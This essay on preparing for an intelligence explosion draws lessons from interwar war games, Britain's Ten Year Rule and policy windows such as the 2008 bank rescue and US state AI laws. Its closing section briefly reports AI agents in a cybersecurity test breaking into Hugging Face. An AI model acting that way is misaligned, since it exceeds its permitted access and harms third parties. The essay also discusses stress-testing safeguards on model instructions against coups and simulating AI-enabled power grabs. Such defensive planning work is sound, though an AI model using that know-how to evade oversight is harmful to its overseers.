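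Researchers at the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI at RAND, an American research organisation, reach a conclusion similar to the Ottawa group's. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. That is a reason to prepare early, but not evidence that people who take part in exercises make better decisions later. Exercises about superintelligence have not faced a real test like the war that eventually followed the naval war games of the 1920s and 1930s.

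Organisers could still measure part of the effect by randomly choosing half of a group of officials to take part, then testing the whole group on a new crisis scenario six months later. Judges would grade the responses without knowing who had taken part. A test with 30 people would detect only a large improvement, so several governments would need to pool their results to detect a smaller one.

Detailed AI scenarios can also be partly checked as time passes. Progress since the Ottawa workshop has almost ruled out its stall scenario, though Cass-Beggs and da Mota deserve little credit for that because they already thought a stall unlikely. A fair assessment would score each claim in a scenario separately, and score what happened separately from when it happened. A story with 20 independent steps, each 90% likely, has only a 12% chance of being entirely right, so one wrong step doesn't discredit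 it. But a vivid story can make readers far too confident that all of it will happen.

### Inviting hostile reviewers

A team can pay a critic who wants its proposal to fail. For a treaty, the critic might be a former diplomat who looks for ways a government could cheat without getting caught. The team publishes the critic's objections with its replies, and ideally an outsider decides which objections succeeded.

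Outside critics catch mistakes that specialists miss. After the Forecasting Research Institute published *Introducing LEAP*, a post about its expert panel, readers objected to how it presented one survey question. The question asked respondents to predict other people's predictions, which is easy to confuse with an ordinary forecast. The institute revised the post and the report, and a blogger called titotal published a full explanation of the error. Arb Research offered $5 for every spreadsheet cell it changed because of a reader's correction. Small payments like this work best for errors that people can check quickly, and flaws in a strategy usually take longer to check.

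Tetlock and colleagues propose a more demanding arrangement for rival schools of thought. The two sides agree on questions they would answer differently and state in advance how much each result would change their minds. A public scorecard then records whether they keep their word. Without such a commitment, sceptics of long-range forecasting can dismiss any success as luck, and its defenders can blame any failure on badly chosen forecasters.

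Reviewers can mislead too. They usually find it easier to criticize what a proposal contains than to notice what it leaves out, and a reviewer from the same small community as the team may share the team's biggest mistake. A team may also learn to write vaguely, because vague proposals attract fewer objections. One remedy is to ask at least one reviewer to write a competing proposal without seeing the team's draft.

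### Piloting a rule or institution

Some proposals can go through a small trial. For three months, an AI company could require one team to get approval from two people in different departments before changing the instructions of the company's most powerful model. A few trusted employees would secretly try to get round the rule. The company would learn how much the rule slows work down, whether staff approve requests without reading them, and which loopholes people find first.

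Pilots are good at finding such everyday problems if they measure what people do. The British trials of AI assistants showed that asking participants how well it went isn't enough. A pilot of the approval rule should include a count of the improper changes that get through, because staff may like a rule that doesn't work.

A clean record in a small number of tests is weak evidence that a safeguard rarely fails. If a safeguard stops all *n* independent attempts to break it, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 30 attempts that is about 10%, which is far too high for protection against a coup. Employees testing the safeguard in a pilot also have much less to gain than real plotters would, and probably worse tools.

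### Signs of uncorrected drift

None of these methods helps a team that ignores the results. A funder who can't judge the research directly can still look for signs that nobody is correcting it:

- Members can't name any event in the next two years that would change their priorities. If fast AI progress and slow AI progress both prove that the same project is urgent, something other than the evidence is keeping it going.
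- Everybody agrees, but they all learned the argument from the same few people. In Tetlock's study, averaging many forecasts beat most individual forecasters, but averaging works much less well when people make the same mistakes. If the errors of ten people have a correlation of 0.5, their average is slightly less accurate than the average of two people whose errors are independent.
- The team reports papers, workshops and citations, but can't point to a decision that anyone made differently because of them.
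- Predicted dates keep slipping by a year or two, and nobody changes the method that produced them.
- Nobody goes back to old predictions, or people count every near miss as a success. Muehlhauser admitted in 2019 that many of Open Philanthropy's own forecasts about its grants were too imprecise to judge, so this happens even to funders who study forecasting.
- The only critics are friends, or people who depend on the same funder.

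A new field will show some of these signs for innocent reasons. Its researchers have to write papers before any official can use them, and they may agree because the evidence is good. To find out why they agree, a funder can ask each researcher separately for probabilities and reasons before the group discusses them, then have an outsider compare the answers. The grant agreement can also name two or three results that would end the project or change its direction, with a date for checking each. If the team can't think of any, the funder should start with a smaller grant to find some.

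## How interwar military planners' foresight fared

Between 1919 and 1939, military planners prepared for a war they expected to be very different from the last one. Aircraft, tanks and radio were improving every year, and nobody had seen major powers fight with large numbers of all three. The planners had to choose weapons, write doctrine and train officers without knowing whose predictions were right. Historians can now compare those predictions with what happened in the Second World War, but nobody can yet make that comparison for people preparing for an intelligence explosion.

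In *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), Williamson Murray, Allan Millett and other historians compare how the main powers handled seven kinds of warfare, including tanks, aircraft carriers and strategic bombing. No country foresaw everything well. Britain's air force helped build a pioneering air defence network based on radar, but at the same time it hardly checked whether its bombers could find a city at night.

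### The United States and the Pacific

The US Navy code-named Japan "Orange" in its plans. Edward Miller's *War Plan Orange* (1991) follows the plan for war with Japan from 1897 to 1945. Its outline hardly changed. Japan would attack the American-held Philippines, and the American fleet would cross the Pacific, defeat the Japanese fleet and blockade Japan. Officers argued for decades about whether to rush to Manila with the whole fleet or capture bases on the way.

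US Navy planners tested their ideas in war games at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. Vlahos (1980), in *The Blue Sword*, counted 318 recorded games between 1919 and 1941. Of the 136 that covered whole campaigns, 127 were against Japan. The class of 1932 spent 304 of the 326 days in its course on gaming.

In the larger games, two teams each commanded a fleet. For every move, the players traced their ships' courses on thin paper, and umpires compared the tracings to see which ships could have sighted one another. Players learned only what they would have known aboard their own ships. When the fleets met, the teams moved to a tiled floor and fought the battle with model ships in three-minute turns, while the umpires worked out the damage from tables.

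The navy also held 21 Fleet Problems, large exercises with real ships, between 1923 and 1940. It planned another but cancelled it because of the war, according to The Tides of History's *Book Review To Train the Fleet for War by Albert Nofi* (2020). *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2017) describes how the games and the exercises improved each other. Umpires at sea used rules based on the games, and the college revised its rules every year using what it learned from the exercises. Games could cover a campaign lasting months, which no exercise could, while exercises showed what ships and crews could do in practice.

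#### Supply and carriers

The war games did most to discredit the rush to Manila. In a 1923 game, the American fleet reached the Philippines with 15 capital ships still active. It ended a 1928 game with ten battleships afloat, and in 1933 only seven came through undamaged, with a fresh Japanese battle fleet waiting for them. These counts use different standards, so they don't show a trend, but after the 1933 game many players said the rush could not work. By 1935 they were advancing from island to island and building a base at Truk on the way. The navy later crossed the Pacific in much the same way, although it bypassed Truk.

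Players also had to work out what such a campaign would need. One 1929 game involved moving about 450,000 soldiers and 1.75 million tons of army supplies to the Philippines, with 470 support ships for the fleet. Those critiquing the 1933 game urged the navy to routinely refuel large warships at sea, six years before it authorised tests of this.

Historians disagree about how well the college taught this subject. Gerald Kennedy (1975), in *United States Naval War College, 1919–1941*, finds that by 1930 its programme increasingly favoured strategy and tactics over logistics, amphibious warfare and joint operations with the army, partly because it lacked data. Both accounts can be right, since officers could learn from a game that they needed 137 oil tankers without learning how to run them.

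Carriers were harder to plan for because aircraft were changing so quickly. Friedman credits the games with several practical lessons:

- Both sides lost aircraft at an enormous rate, so the US Navy set up programmes to train large numbers of pilots before the war. Japan did not, and once its experienced pilots were dead, its carriers were nearly useless.
- Carriers' flight decks were often put out of action. The navy therefore wanted decks that crews could repair quickly, and Friedman thinks that without them it would have had no working carriers in the Pacific at crucial times in 1942 and 1943.
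- A fleet among Japanese-held islands could face attack from any direction. A student named Roscoe MacFall devised a circular formation to deal with this, and a fellow student, Chester Nimitz, later persuaded the fleet to adopt it.

These examples are better evidence of foresight than the American victory because they connect a result in a war game to a decision and then to an event in the war. The victory also depended on the United States having far more factories than Japan.

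#### What the players missed

Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific fleet, said after the war that players at the college had at one time or another experienced everything that happened in the Pacific except the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships. In the Philippines campaign, these attacks hit 130 US and Allied combat ships, sank 20 and killed at least 1,400 sailors, according to the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command.

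The remark is too generous, since Friedman's own list of omissions is much longer. The players never foresaw that carriers would replace battleships as the most important ships, and radar does not seem to have affected their games. No surviving game includes the attack on Pearl Harbor, though American carriers had surprised the Hawaiian defences in a 1932 exercise. Nobody imagined that Germany's conquests in Europe would leave South-East Asia's colonies open to Japan, or that the navy would have to defend Australia by fighting around Guadalcanal. The players also gave little attention to a submarine campaign against Japanese merchant ships, which proved devastating.

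In his remark, Nimitz also confuses covering a possibility with predicting it. Almost any battle will resemble at least one of 318 games. That coverage helps an officer react to a surprise, but it doesn't help a planner choose which possibility to prepare for. Nimitz was a loyal graduate of the college, too, and in a 1965 letter to its president, Charles Melson, he credited it with whatever success he had achieved in strategy and tactics.

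According to Friedman, the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise because the officers who played Japan behaved like Americans with Japanese ships and bases. They knew how many pilots the United States was training, so they assumed Japan would train plenty too. This made it hard to foresee that Japan would run out of skilled pilots and turn to suicide attacks.

The same assumption affected the Battle of Leyte Gulf in October 1944. Nimitz had told Admiral William Halsey to treat the Japanese carriers as his main target. Japan used the carriers, which had hardly any effective pilots left, as bait. Halsey chased them, leaving the American landing force exposed to a powerful group of Japanese battleships and cruisers. A few American destroyers and small carriers had to hold that group off.

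Crews also needed to practise for the dangers that planners foresaw. Players in the US Navy's war games often faced Japanese torpedo attacks at night, but the navy held few realistic night exercises because it considered them too dangerous and too politically risky. It then suffered badly in the night battles of the Solomon Islands.

#### How much the games deserve the credit

When the United States entered the war, all but one of the navy's admirals had graduated from the college. Caffrey (2018), in a review of *Playing War*, puts the share at 99% for the navy's wartime admirals. The training had spread widely, but almost every admiral, successful or not, had played the games, so there is almost nobody to compare the graduates with.

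In *Playing War*, Lillard (2013) attributes the games' effect to their persistence, ubiquity and flexibility, and denies that they were particularly innovative. Officers who later worked together had spent a year on the same problems. That explanation fits the timing. The college's influence fell after the navy moved it into the education system in 1934, and parts of its programme had stagnated by 1940, but the navy still entered the war with senior officers who had learned to think about a long Pacific campaign.

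Its records also lasted longer than its influence. Logel (2016), reviewing the book version of *Playing War*, singles out a report in which Captain Wilbur Van Auken summarised the lessons of all the war games against Japan from 1927 to 1933. A lucky roll or a bad commander can make a single game misleading, and few organisations compare six years of games.

Japan held war games too, so gaming alone can't explain the difference. CIMSEC, an American organisation that publishes on maritime security, notes that Japanese planners changed parts of the Pearl Harbor attack because of their games but failed to examine a crucial weakness in the plan for Midway, where Japan lost four carriers. According to the Japanese airman Mitsuo Fuchida, the umpire of the Midway game ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the officer in charge, reduced the loss to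 one carrier and then let that ship return for the next stage of the game.

### Germany's study of its defeat

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and prohibited tanks, military aircraft and a general staff. Hans von Seeckt, who ran the office that secretly took over the general staff's work, started with the war Germany had just lost. He set up 57 committees to study it, according to *Truppenamt*, an encyclopedia article on that office. They had to write short reports on four questions:

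1. Which situations arose in the war that nobody had considered beforehand?
2. How well did prewar ideas work in those situations?
3. What guidelines did the army develop for new weapons?
4. Which new problems still have no solution?

These are good questions for any group that wants to learn from experience. The second question requires officers to compare their old beliefs with events, and the fourth gives them a list of things to work on. In *Transformation of the German Reichsheer*, Skinner considers Germany the only major combatant to study the war's tactical and operational lessons thoroughly and systematically. Britain didn't appoint a committee to study them until 1932, and the head of the army then restricted the circulation of its more critical findings.

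The German army also tested its ideas for two decades. It practised with dummy tanks, trained crews secretly in the Soviet Union and later held large manoeuvres with real armoured divisions. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* describes how every unit from the battalion upward held war games, partly because live exercises cost too much. Officers toured the regions where they expected to fight and planned campaigns there.

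The German army kept criticising itself after it started winning. Germany defeated Poland in about five weeks in 1939, but the army's reports complained of cautious commanders, weak infantry attacks and poor discipline, and its leaders spent the winter retraining the troops. In a war game in February 1940, General Heinz Guderian proposed crossing the river Meuse, at the edge of the French defences, on the fifth day of an invasion. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, thought the ninth or tenth day more realistic, but in the actual invasion Guderian's troops crossed on the fourth day.

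Germany's foresight was much worse about the war as a whole. Its officers studied how to win a campaign against a neighbour and paid far less attention to supply, industry and intelligence. In December 1940, staff games for the invasion of the Soviet Union suggested that Germany had barely enough troops, but the planning went ahead. An army can therefore become very good at something its country should not attempt. Early work could fail in the same way if people planned brilliantly how to get a law passed but never examined whether the law was a good idea.

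### France's controlled battle

France also had a specific enemy and a recent war to study. Its army concluded that modern firepower favoured the defender, and that an attack could succeed only if infantry, tanks and artillery advanced together in careful stages. This doctrine, known as the methodical battle, suited an army made up largely of reservists and briefly trained conscripts, who would struggle to improvise.

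The Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications along the border with Germany, followed from similar reasoning. France had fewer young men than Germany and needed time to mobilise. The forts would protect its industry in the north-east with relatively few soldiers, while its best forces met the expected main German attack in Belgium. The line largely did its job, since the main German attack avoided it, though popular histories treat it as a ridiculous mistake.

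The disaster happened further north-west, in the Ardennes, a hilly forest that French commanders thought would slow an army down. In 1938 one of them, General André-Gaston Prételat, tested this in a map exercise in which German troops came through the forest and reached the Meuse in 60 hours. General Maurice Gamelin, who would command the French army in the war, thought Prételat too pessimistic and did not change the plan. In May 1940 the Germans took slightly less than 60 hours. They crossed the river before France could bring up enough reserves, and the doctrine of methodical battle left French commanders too slow to respond.

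Two years before the invasion, France's planners had a trial that exposed the flaw, but they lacked a way to make such a result count against the official view. In 1935 Gamelin had required officers to get approval before publishing on military doctrine, so those most likely to raise the flaw publicly needed permission from the people they would be criticising. This was a particularly damaging form of premature entrenchment, because each year's training made the doctrine harder to replace.

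### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed forces to plan their budgets on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, had the government change the rule so that the ten years began again every day. The cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had invaded Manchuria and attacked Shanghai.

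Britain's Ten Year Rule, which told planners to assume no great war for ten years, was accurate as a forecast for most of the time it was in force. No great war came in the ten years after 1919, and the same forecast made in 1928 would also have been right, because the war began 11 years later. By 1932, however, war was only seven years away. The rule failed mainly because it depended on Britain being able to rearm quickly once danger appeared. Meanwhile, firms that made heavy guns and armour lost orders and skilled workers. When Britain rearmed in the late 1930s, it had so little capacity left that it ordered armour for new aircraft carriers from Czechoslovakia.

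This deferral was sensible for several years, because weapons bought in 1920 would have been obsolete by 1939. But the government could have saved most of that money and still paid to keep a few factories and design teams going. It also made the ten years restart automatically, which put the burden of proof on anyone who thought war was getting closer. A foundation could make the same mistake if it decides every year that AI advisors are still a few years away and that a problem can wait for them.

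The British navy's plan for war with Japan had a related weakness. The navy would send a fleet to Singapore, and the planners assumed this would force Japan to come south and fight. Friedman finds no sign in later accounts that they asked what they would do if Japan declined. They also expected a fairly safe voyage, so they had less reason than the Americans to imagine months of air attack on the way.

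### The forecasts of death from the air

The most famous interwar forecast was that bombing would destroy cities within days. The Italian general Giulio Douhet made the classic case for this theory in *The Command of the Air* (1921), arguing that no defence could stop a determined force of bombers and that civilians under attack would soon make their government surrender. He thought armies and navies only had to hold out while the bombers won the war. Many air officers in Britain and the United States held similar views, and the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through".

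Britain's Air Staff expected about 50 casualties for each ton of bombs, a third of them deaths, according to Richard Titmuss's official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950). The Air Staff based this rate on a small number of German raids on London in 1917 and 1918. By 1937, officials were planning for a 60-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties per ton, those totals imply 36,000 tons of bombs.

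German bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the war. The Blitz, the main bombing campaign, killed about 43,000 in eight months, or around 175 a day, compared with the forecast of 10,000 a day. The Germans dropped a little over 40,000 tons in the Blitz, so the Air Staff's forecast of the total was not far off, but the bombing took four times as long as forecast. The larger error was in deaths per ton, which turned out to be about one instead of 17.

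The planners had relied on a few raids that caught people in crowded streets and buildings with little warning. In the Second World War, people had shelters and sirens, and many had left the cities. Some of the gap between the forecast and the outcome therefore came from precautions that the forecast had inspired. A warning that leads people to protect themselves will look exaggerated afterwards, but sheltering cannot plausibly explain an error this large.

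Forecasters also misjudged how people would behave. In 1938 a group of psychiatrists told the government to expect three to four million psychiatric cases in the first six months. Hospitals had no such influx of patients, and most people kept going to work.

#### What Britain did with the forecast

Some of the preparations were wasteful or harmful. In 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. When war began, hospitals sent home about 140,000 patients, some of them seriously ill, to free beds for casualties who did not arrive for a year. The official evacuation scheme moved about 1.5 million people out of the cities in a few days, but some 900,000 had returned by January 1940, before any heavy bombing. Fear of air attack also influenced the government when it gave way to Hitler over Czechoslovakia in 1938.

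Other preparations proved very useful. The emergency hospital service brought hundreds of hospitals into one national system, which treated casualties of all kinds and later made the National Health Service easier to create. Local authorities had shelters, wardens and rescue teams when the bombing began.

The most valuable result was radar. After bombers repeatedly got through in the air exercises of 1934, the Air Ministry asked a committee of scientists to look for new methods of defence. In February 1935 the physicist Robert Watson-Watt showed that radio waves reflected from a bomber could reveal it several miles away. The air force spent the next few years practising how to turn these sightings into orders for fighter pilots, and in December 1937 the government gave fighters priority over bombers. The system was ready for the Battle of Britain in 1940.

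Radar, shelters and a national hospital service were useful at almost any level of bombing, but the burial forms and emptied wards made sense only if the casualty estimate was roughly right. Someone preparing for an intelligence explosion faces forecasts at least as uncertain, and should favour measures that would still be worth having if the forecast were wrong by a factor of ten.

#### The bombers nobody tested

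The air force never examined its own bombing as carefully. Bomber crews had little practice finding targets at night, in cloud or under fire. A government study in August 1941 compared crews' reports with photographs and found that only a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. American planners expected bombers to defend themselves without fighter escorts, but in October 1943 the Americans lost 60 of 291 bombers in a raid on the German town of Schweinfurt.

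Bombing eventually did enormous damage to German industry and fuel supplies, but Germany fought on until Allied armies had occupied most of the country. Douhet's defenders can point to Japan, which surrendered days after two atomic bombings, though it was also under blockade and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it. Even if the atomic bombs caused the surrender, they depended on physics that nobody knew in 1921. The bombers that people bought in the 1930s because of Douhet's theory could not do what their buyers expected.

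The theory went untested for so long partly because air forces needed it. Britain's air force had to justify its independence from the army and navy, and its best argument was that it could win wars by itself. Organisations that do early work can also be tempted to leave their assumptions untested, since a group whose funding depends on one danger has little reason to pay for a test that might show that the danger is minor.

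### What separated better planning from worse

Having a specific problem to plan for helped a great deal. Murray and Millett emphasise this in explaining which innovations succeeded, and the American navy is their obvious example. It had a named opponent, a known ocean and a definite task, so its planners could learn from a war game where a plan failed and how many more tankers it needed. The British army, by contrast, did not know until early 1939 whether the government would send it to fight in Europe. But a clear problem was not enough, since France had an equally specific opponent and still planned badly.

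Repeated trials mattered when somebody was really trying to defeat the plan. The American players tried the Pacific crossing many times against officers who wanted to stop them, and their fleets kept reaching the Philippines in a weakened state. A single exercise is easy to explain away, as Gamelin did with Prételat's, but the supporters of a rush across the Pacific could no longer explain away so many similar results.

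The American games also continued past the first battle. Friedman thinks this explains why American officers foresaw the need for bases, spare pilots and repairs, while the British and Japanese navies concentrated on one decisive battle. Most exercises on advanced AI last a day or so and end with the crisis. An exercise on rules for digital minds could instead cover several imagined years, with new officials, budget cuts and a company that finds a loophole, to see whether anyone still enforces the rules at the end.

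Honest reporting may have made the most difference. After defeating Poland, the German army looked for faults in its own performance. Ugaki, by contrast, changed the result of a war game, and Gamelin dismissed the result of another. In each case, a more junior officer's career depended on the person who would hear the bad news. An outside umpire should therefore report to someone other than the plan's author.

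Officers passed on more of the lessons than documents did, because some who played in 1923 were running the fleet 20 years later, but they passed on the mistakes too. The players spent much of their time preparing for a great clash of battleships, which never came in the form they imagined. Moretz, in a review of *Blue versus Orange*, notes that the college still gave fights between surface ships a prominent place in its teaching in 1946, after carriers had won the Pacific war.

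### Whether the comparison holds for an intelligence explosion

Hindsight makes some planners look wiser than they were. The American navy's work on Japan is famous because Japan attacked. Of the 106 purely tactical games that Vlahos lists, 49 were against Japan and 52 were against Britain, in preparation for a war that never came. A fair estimate of what planning achieves has to include the games against Britain, although some of what the players learned about handling a fleet would have been useful against any opponent.

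It is also hard to separate the effects of planning from other causes when there are only a few countries to compare. Germany beat France in 1940 partly because of good training and partly because the French sent their best reserves to the wrong place. If the French had guarded the Ardennes better, historians might now call their doctrine of methodical battle prudent and Guderian reckless.

Interwar planners had just fought a war, which gave them a great advantage. Seeckt's committees could question men who had been at the front. Nobody has lived through an intelligence explosion, so the closest substitutes are smaller events, such as the first cases of AI agents causing serious damage or of a government having to respond to a sudden jump in AI ability. Seeckt's four questions would suit these events well. But the Air Staff also used evidence from the previous war, and the few raids on London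 misled it badly. Early AI incidents could mislead people in the same way if the next systems behave differently.

The interwar planners also had more time. Eight years passed between the 1933 game and Pearl Harbor, which gave the navy time to change its plans, build ships and promote the people who had learned the lesson. If events moved ten times as fast, the same interval would last less than ten months, so people would have to learn a comparable lesson about AI before the intelligence explosion began.

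The greatest difference is probably the opponent. American officers knew roughly how many battleships Japan had, because treaties limited the number, and the geography of the Pacific was fixed. They still failed to imagine how Japan would respond to losing its pilots. People in an exercise about superintelligence will probably do worse than the Americans who played Japan, because they have to play an actor that is cleverer than they are and may not want anything a human would want.

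The comparison is most useful for problems whose main actors are still familiar people and institutions. A team studying how a president might use AI to seize power knows the constitution, the chain of command and the location of the data centres. It can simulate the plot many times, let one side try hard to win and record where the safeguards fail. A similar exercise on what people owe to digital minds would mostly test the team's own assumptions, because nobody yet knows who the parties will be or what they will need.

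## Preparing proposals for a political opening

Even a well-tested proposal has no effect until someone with authority adopts it, and officials are usually busy with other things. When they suddenly want to act, they tend to choose from proposals that already exist. People who want to influence that choice have to finish most of their work before anyone asks for it.

### How policy windows open

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide, so that change becomes possible. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied health and transport policy in the US federal government for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three "streams" that mostly run separately, which Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, summarise:

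- Problems: officials can attend to only a tiny fraction of the problems they are responsible for, and their attention jumps from one to another, often after a dramatic event.
- Policies: specialists propose, criticise and recombine solutions, sometimes for decades, until enough of them find one acceptable. Kingdon called this "softening".
- Politics: officials gain a motive and an opportunity to act, for example because the public mood shifts or a new government takes office.

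Political attention shifts much faster than people can develop solutions, so anyone who starts drafting a proposal when a political opening appears is too late. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) explains that effective advocates prepare a solution first, then wait for a problem to attach it to.

The economist Milton Friedman made a similar argument in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, quoted in Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023). He wrote that only a real or perceived crisis produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". Kingdon's account requires more than a written proposal, because the people who would have to accept the idea must first argue about it and change it.

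The theory is hard to test because almost any successful law can be described afterwards as three streams meeting. Researchers published 311 applications of it between 2000 and 2014, but most used it superficially. Some later findings are more useful for planning. A study of Canadian politics that Cairney cites found that elections were the most frequent source of windows, so a team can plan for many of them in advance. Advocates seem to have more influence in small jurisdictions than in Washington, and governments can skip much of the softening by copying a policy from elsewhere. Cairney also warns that officials often adopt a vague solution to a poorly defined problem, which leaves nothing specific to carry out.

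### The bank rescue plan of 2008

In February 2008 the US treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, asked his staff to work out with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, what the government could do if the financial system got worse. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton 2018), written by three officials who worked on the rescue, describes this request. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed the next month. Swagel (2009), who wrote the resulting memo with his colleague Neel Kashkari, recalls it going through more than a dozen versions. In April Swagel, Kashkari and Paulson took it to Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

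The "Break the Glass" memo outlined a possible government fund of $500 billion and four ways the government could intervene. It could buy bad mortgage assets from banks, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages. All four needed approval from Congress, which the officials saw no chance of getting while the economy was still growing. They also feared that asking and being refused might start the panic they wanted to prevent. Swagel thought Congress would act only once Paulson and Bernanke could say that the financial system was close to collapse, when it might be too late.

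That moment came in September, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The Treasury returned to the options from the spring and asked for $700 billion, and Congress passed a law by 3 October. Treasury and central bank staff had already spent months discussing the main choices, which probably saved them days.

But the preparation had serious gaps. Paulson strongly preferred buying bad assets, partly because he disliked state ownership of banks, so he took that plan to Congress. Within days of the law's passage, his staff concluded that buying assets would be too slow. There were more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, and the Treasury could not expect to run even small test auctions until December. The Treasury decided to put up to $250 billion directly into banks instead. Jester and colleagues reckoned that a dollar invested in a bank could support $8 to $12 of lending,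 while a dollar spent on bad assets removed only a dollar of them.

The Treasury could make this switch because the law also let it, after consulting the Federal Reserve, buy any other financial instrument it judged necessary for stability. Some staff had doubted the favoured plan from the start and wanted broad powers in case it failed. They still had to design the investment terms in about ten days.

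The legal text was the weakest part. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft that barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. This caused an uproar, and the final law added several layers of oversight. Swagel calls the sparse draft a communications mistake. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on its first vote, and share prices fell almost 9% that day. Many members would have voted against any bank rescue, however well drafted, but the Treasury had had five months to prepare a better text. It could not easily have shown that text to Congress in advance, though, because a leak might have frightened investors. People preparing for a crisis that depends on confidence may have to do less of the softening up that Kingdon recommends.

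The memo may also have mattered less than its fame suggests. Britain announced its own plan to invest in banks on 8 October, several days before the United States did, so American officials might have reached the same decision without the memo.

### When a ready plan does harm

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The Justice Department had sought some of its surveillance powers in earlier years without success, so part of the text had already been written. The House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a more careful, more limited bill, but House leaders replaced it with one much closer to the Senate's, and most members had little time to read the new bill before they voted.

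One section gave investigators across the country clear authority to search a property and tell the owner later. In the 2013 fiscal year, investigators made more than 11,000 requests for such warrants or extensions of them, and only about 50 concerned terrorism. Congress had adopted the power in response to terrorism, though some people will think it useful against drug dealers.

A crisis therefore favours proposals that are already written and suit the people in charge, whether or not they fit the crisis. A team can reduce this danger by stating in its proposal which problem the proposal is meant to solve and limiting any new power to that problem. The team should also ask a hostile reviewer how a government could misuse the proposal if it passed in a week with no further debate.

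### How many plans go unused

Histories of policy windows make prepared plans look more successful than they are, because people rarely write about plans that were never adopted. Good counts of how often such plans succeed are hard to find. In recent US Congresses, only about 2% of the bills introduced became law under their own names, though legislators folded parts of others into larger bills. Legislators also introduce many bills that they never expect to pass, so the figure probably understates a serious proposal's chances.

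Two other plans from the same crisis achieved little. In 2007 the Treasury encouraged three large banks to pool more than $75 billion to buy assets from struggling investment funds, but the banks disagreed about prices and the scheme never started. A mortgage programme called Hope for Homeowners became law. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that an earlier version would help about 400,000 homeowners, but few had refinanced through the programme by mid-2009.

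Governments sometimes adopt ideas that were rejected earlier. In 2008 Treasury economists suggested tying a proposed mortgage insurance payment to the fall in local house prices, so that lenders would gain less from foreclosing. The agency running the scheme declined, but the Obama administration included the idea in its own plan a few months later. Anyone keeping a rejected proposal should record why people turned it down, because a change of government may remove the objection.

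Suppose each serious proposal takes two person-years to prepare and has a 5% chance of adoption. A funder would pay for an average of 40 person-years per adopted proposal. Ten such proposals would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one success if their chances were independent. If all ten depended on the same event, such as a failed coup, that chance would be lower, so preparing for several different events is better. Because most proposals would still fail, it is also better to prefer work with parts that other people can reuse, such as a good legal definition.

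### What was ready when US states regulated AI

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a broad law on the most powerful AI models. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have created a state board to oversee safety rules for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend an approach. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had lobbied against the bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

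In February 2025 Wiener introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, which mainly protected whistleblowers at AI companies. After the experts published their final report in June, Wiener amended the bill to follow it more closely, as Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* recounts. Newsom signed it in September, a year after his veto, and the announcement from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) mentions the report he had commissioned. The bill also drew on what companies were already doing, and Wiener's office described it as writing their voluntary safety commitments into law.

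So Wiener already had a bill moving through the legislature when the governor's own experts gave him something the governor could accept. A senator who started in June without a bill would have had about three months to find sponsors, draft a text and negotiate with opponents.

Getting the law passed meant making it much weaker. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what the bill lost, including independent audits from 2030. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue at which a developer faces the strictest rules rose from $100 million to $500 million. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't prescribe how well they have to do it. Only the provisions that survived can count as a success for early work.

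New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed its own bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled in significant part on the two earlier laws. Copying like this lets a government skip years of softening. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market.

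Illinois also went further than the laws it copied. From 2028, large developers must pay for an independent audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. California's legislators had considered such audits and dropped them a year earlier. The drafters in Illinois may or may not have worked from that version, but the example shows that a provision that fails in one place can succeed soon afterwards in another.

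These laws deal mainly with catastrophes such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Legislators who want to act on digital minds or claims to resources in space have much less to copy, so drafting bills on those subjects is probably more useful than drafting another disclosure bill.

### The openings of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By Kingdon's standard they had a problem and growing political support but not yet a finished proposal, because they were still asking for help to develop a solution.

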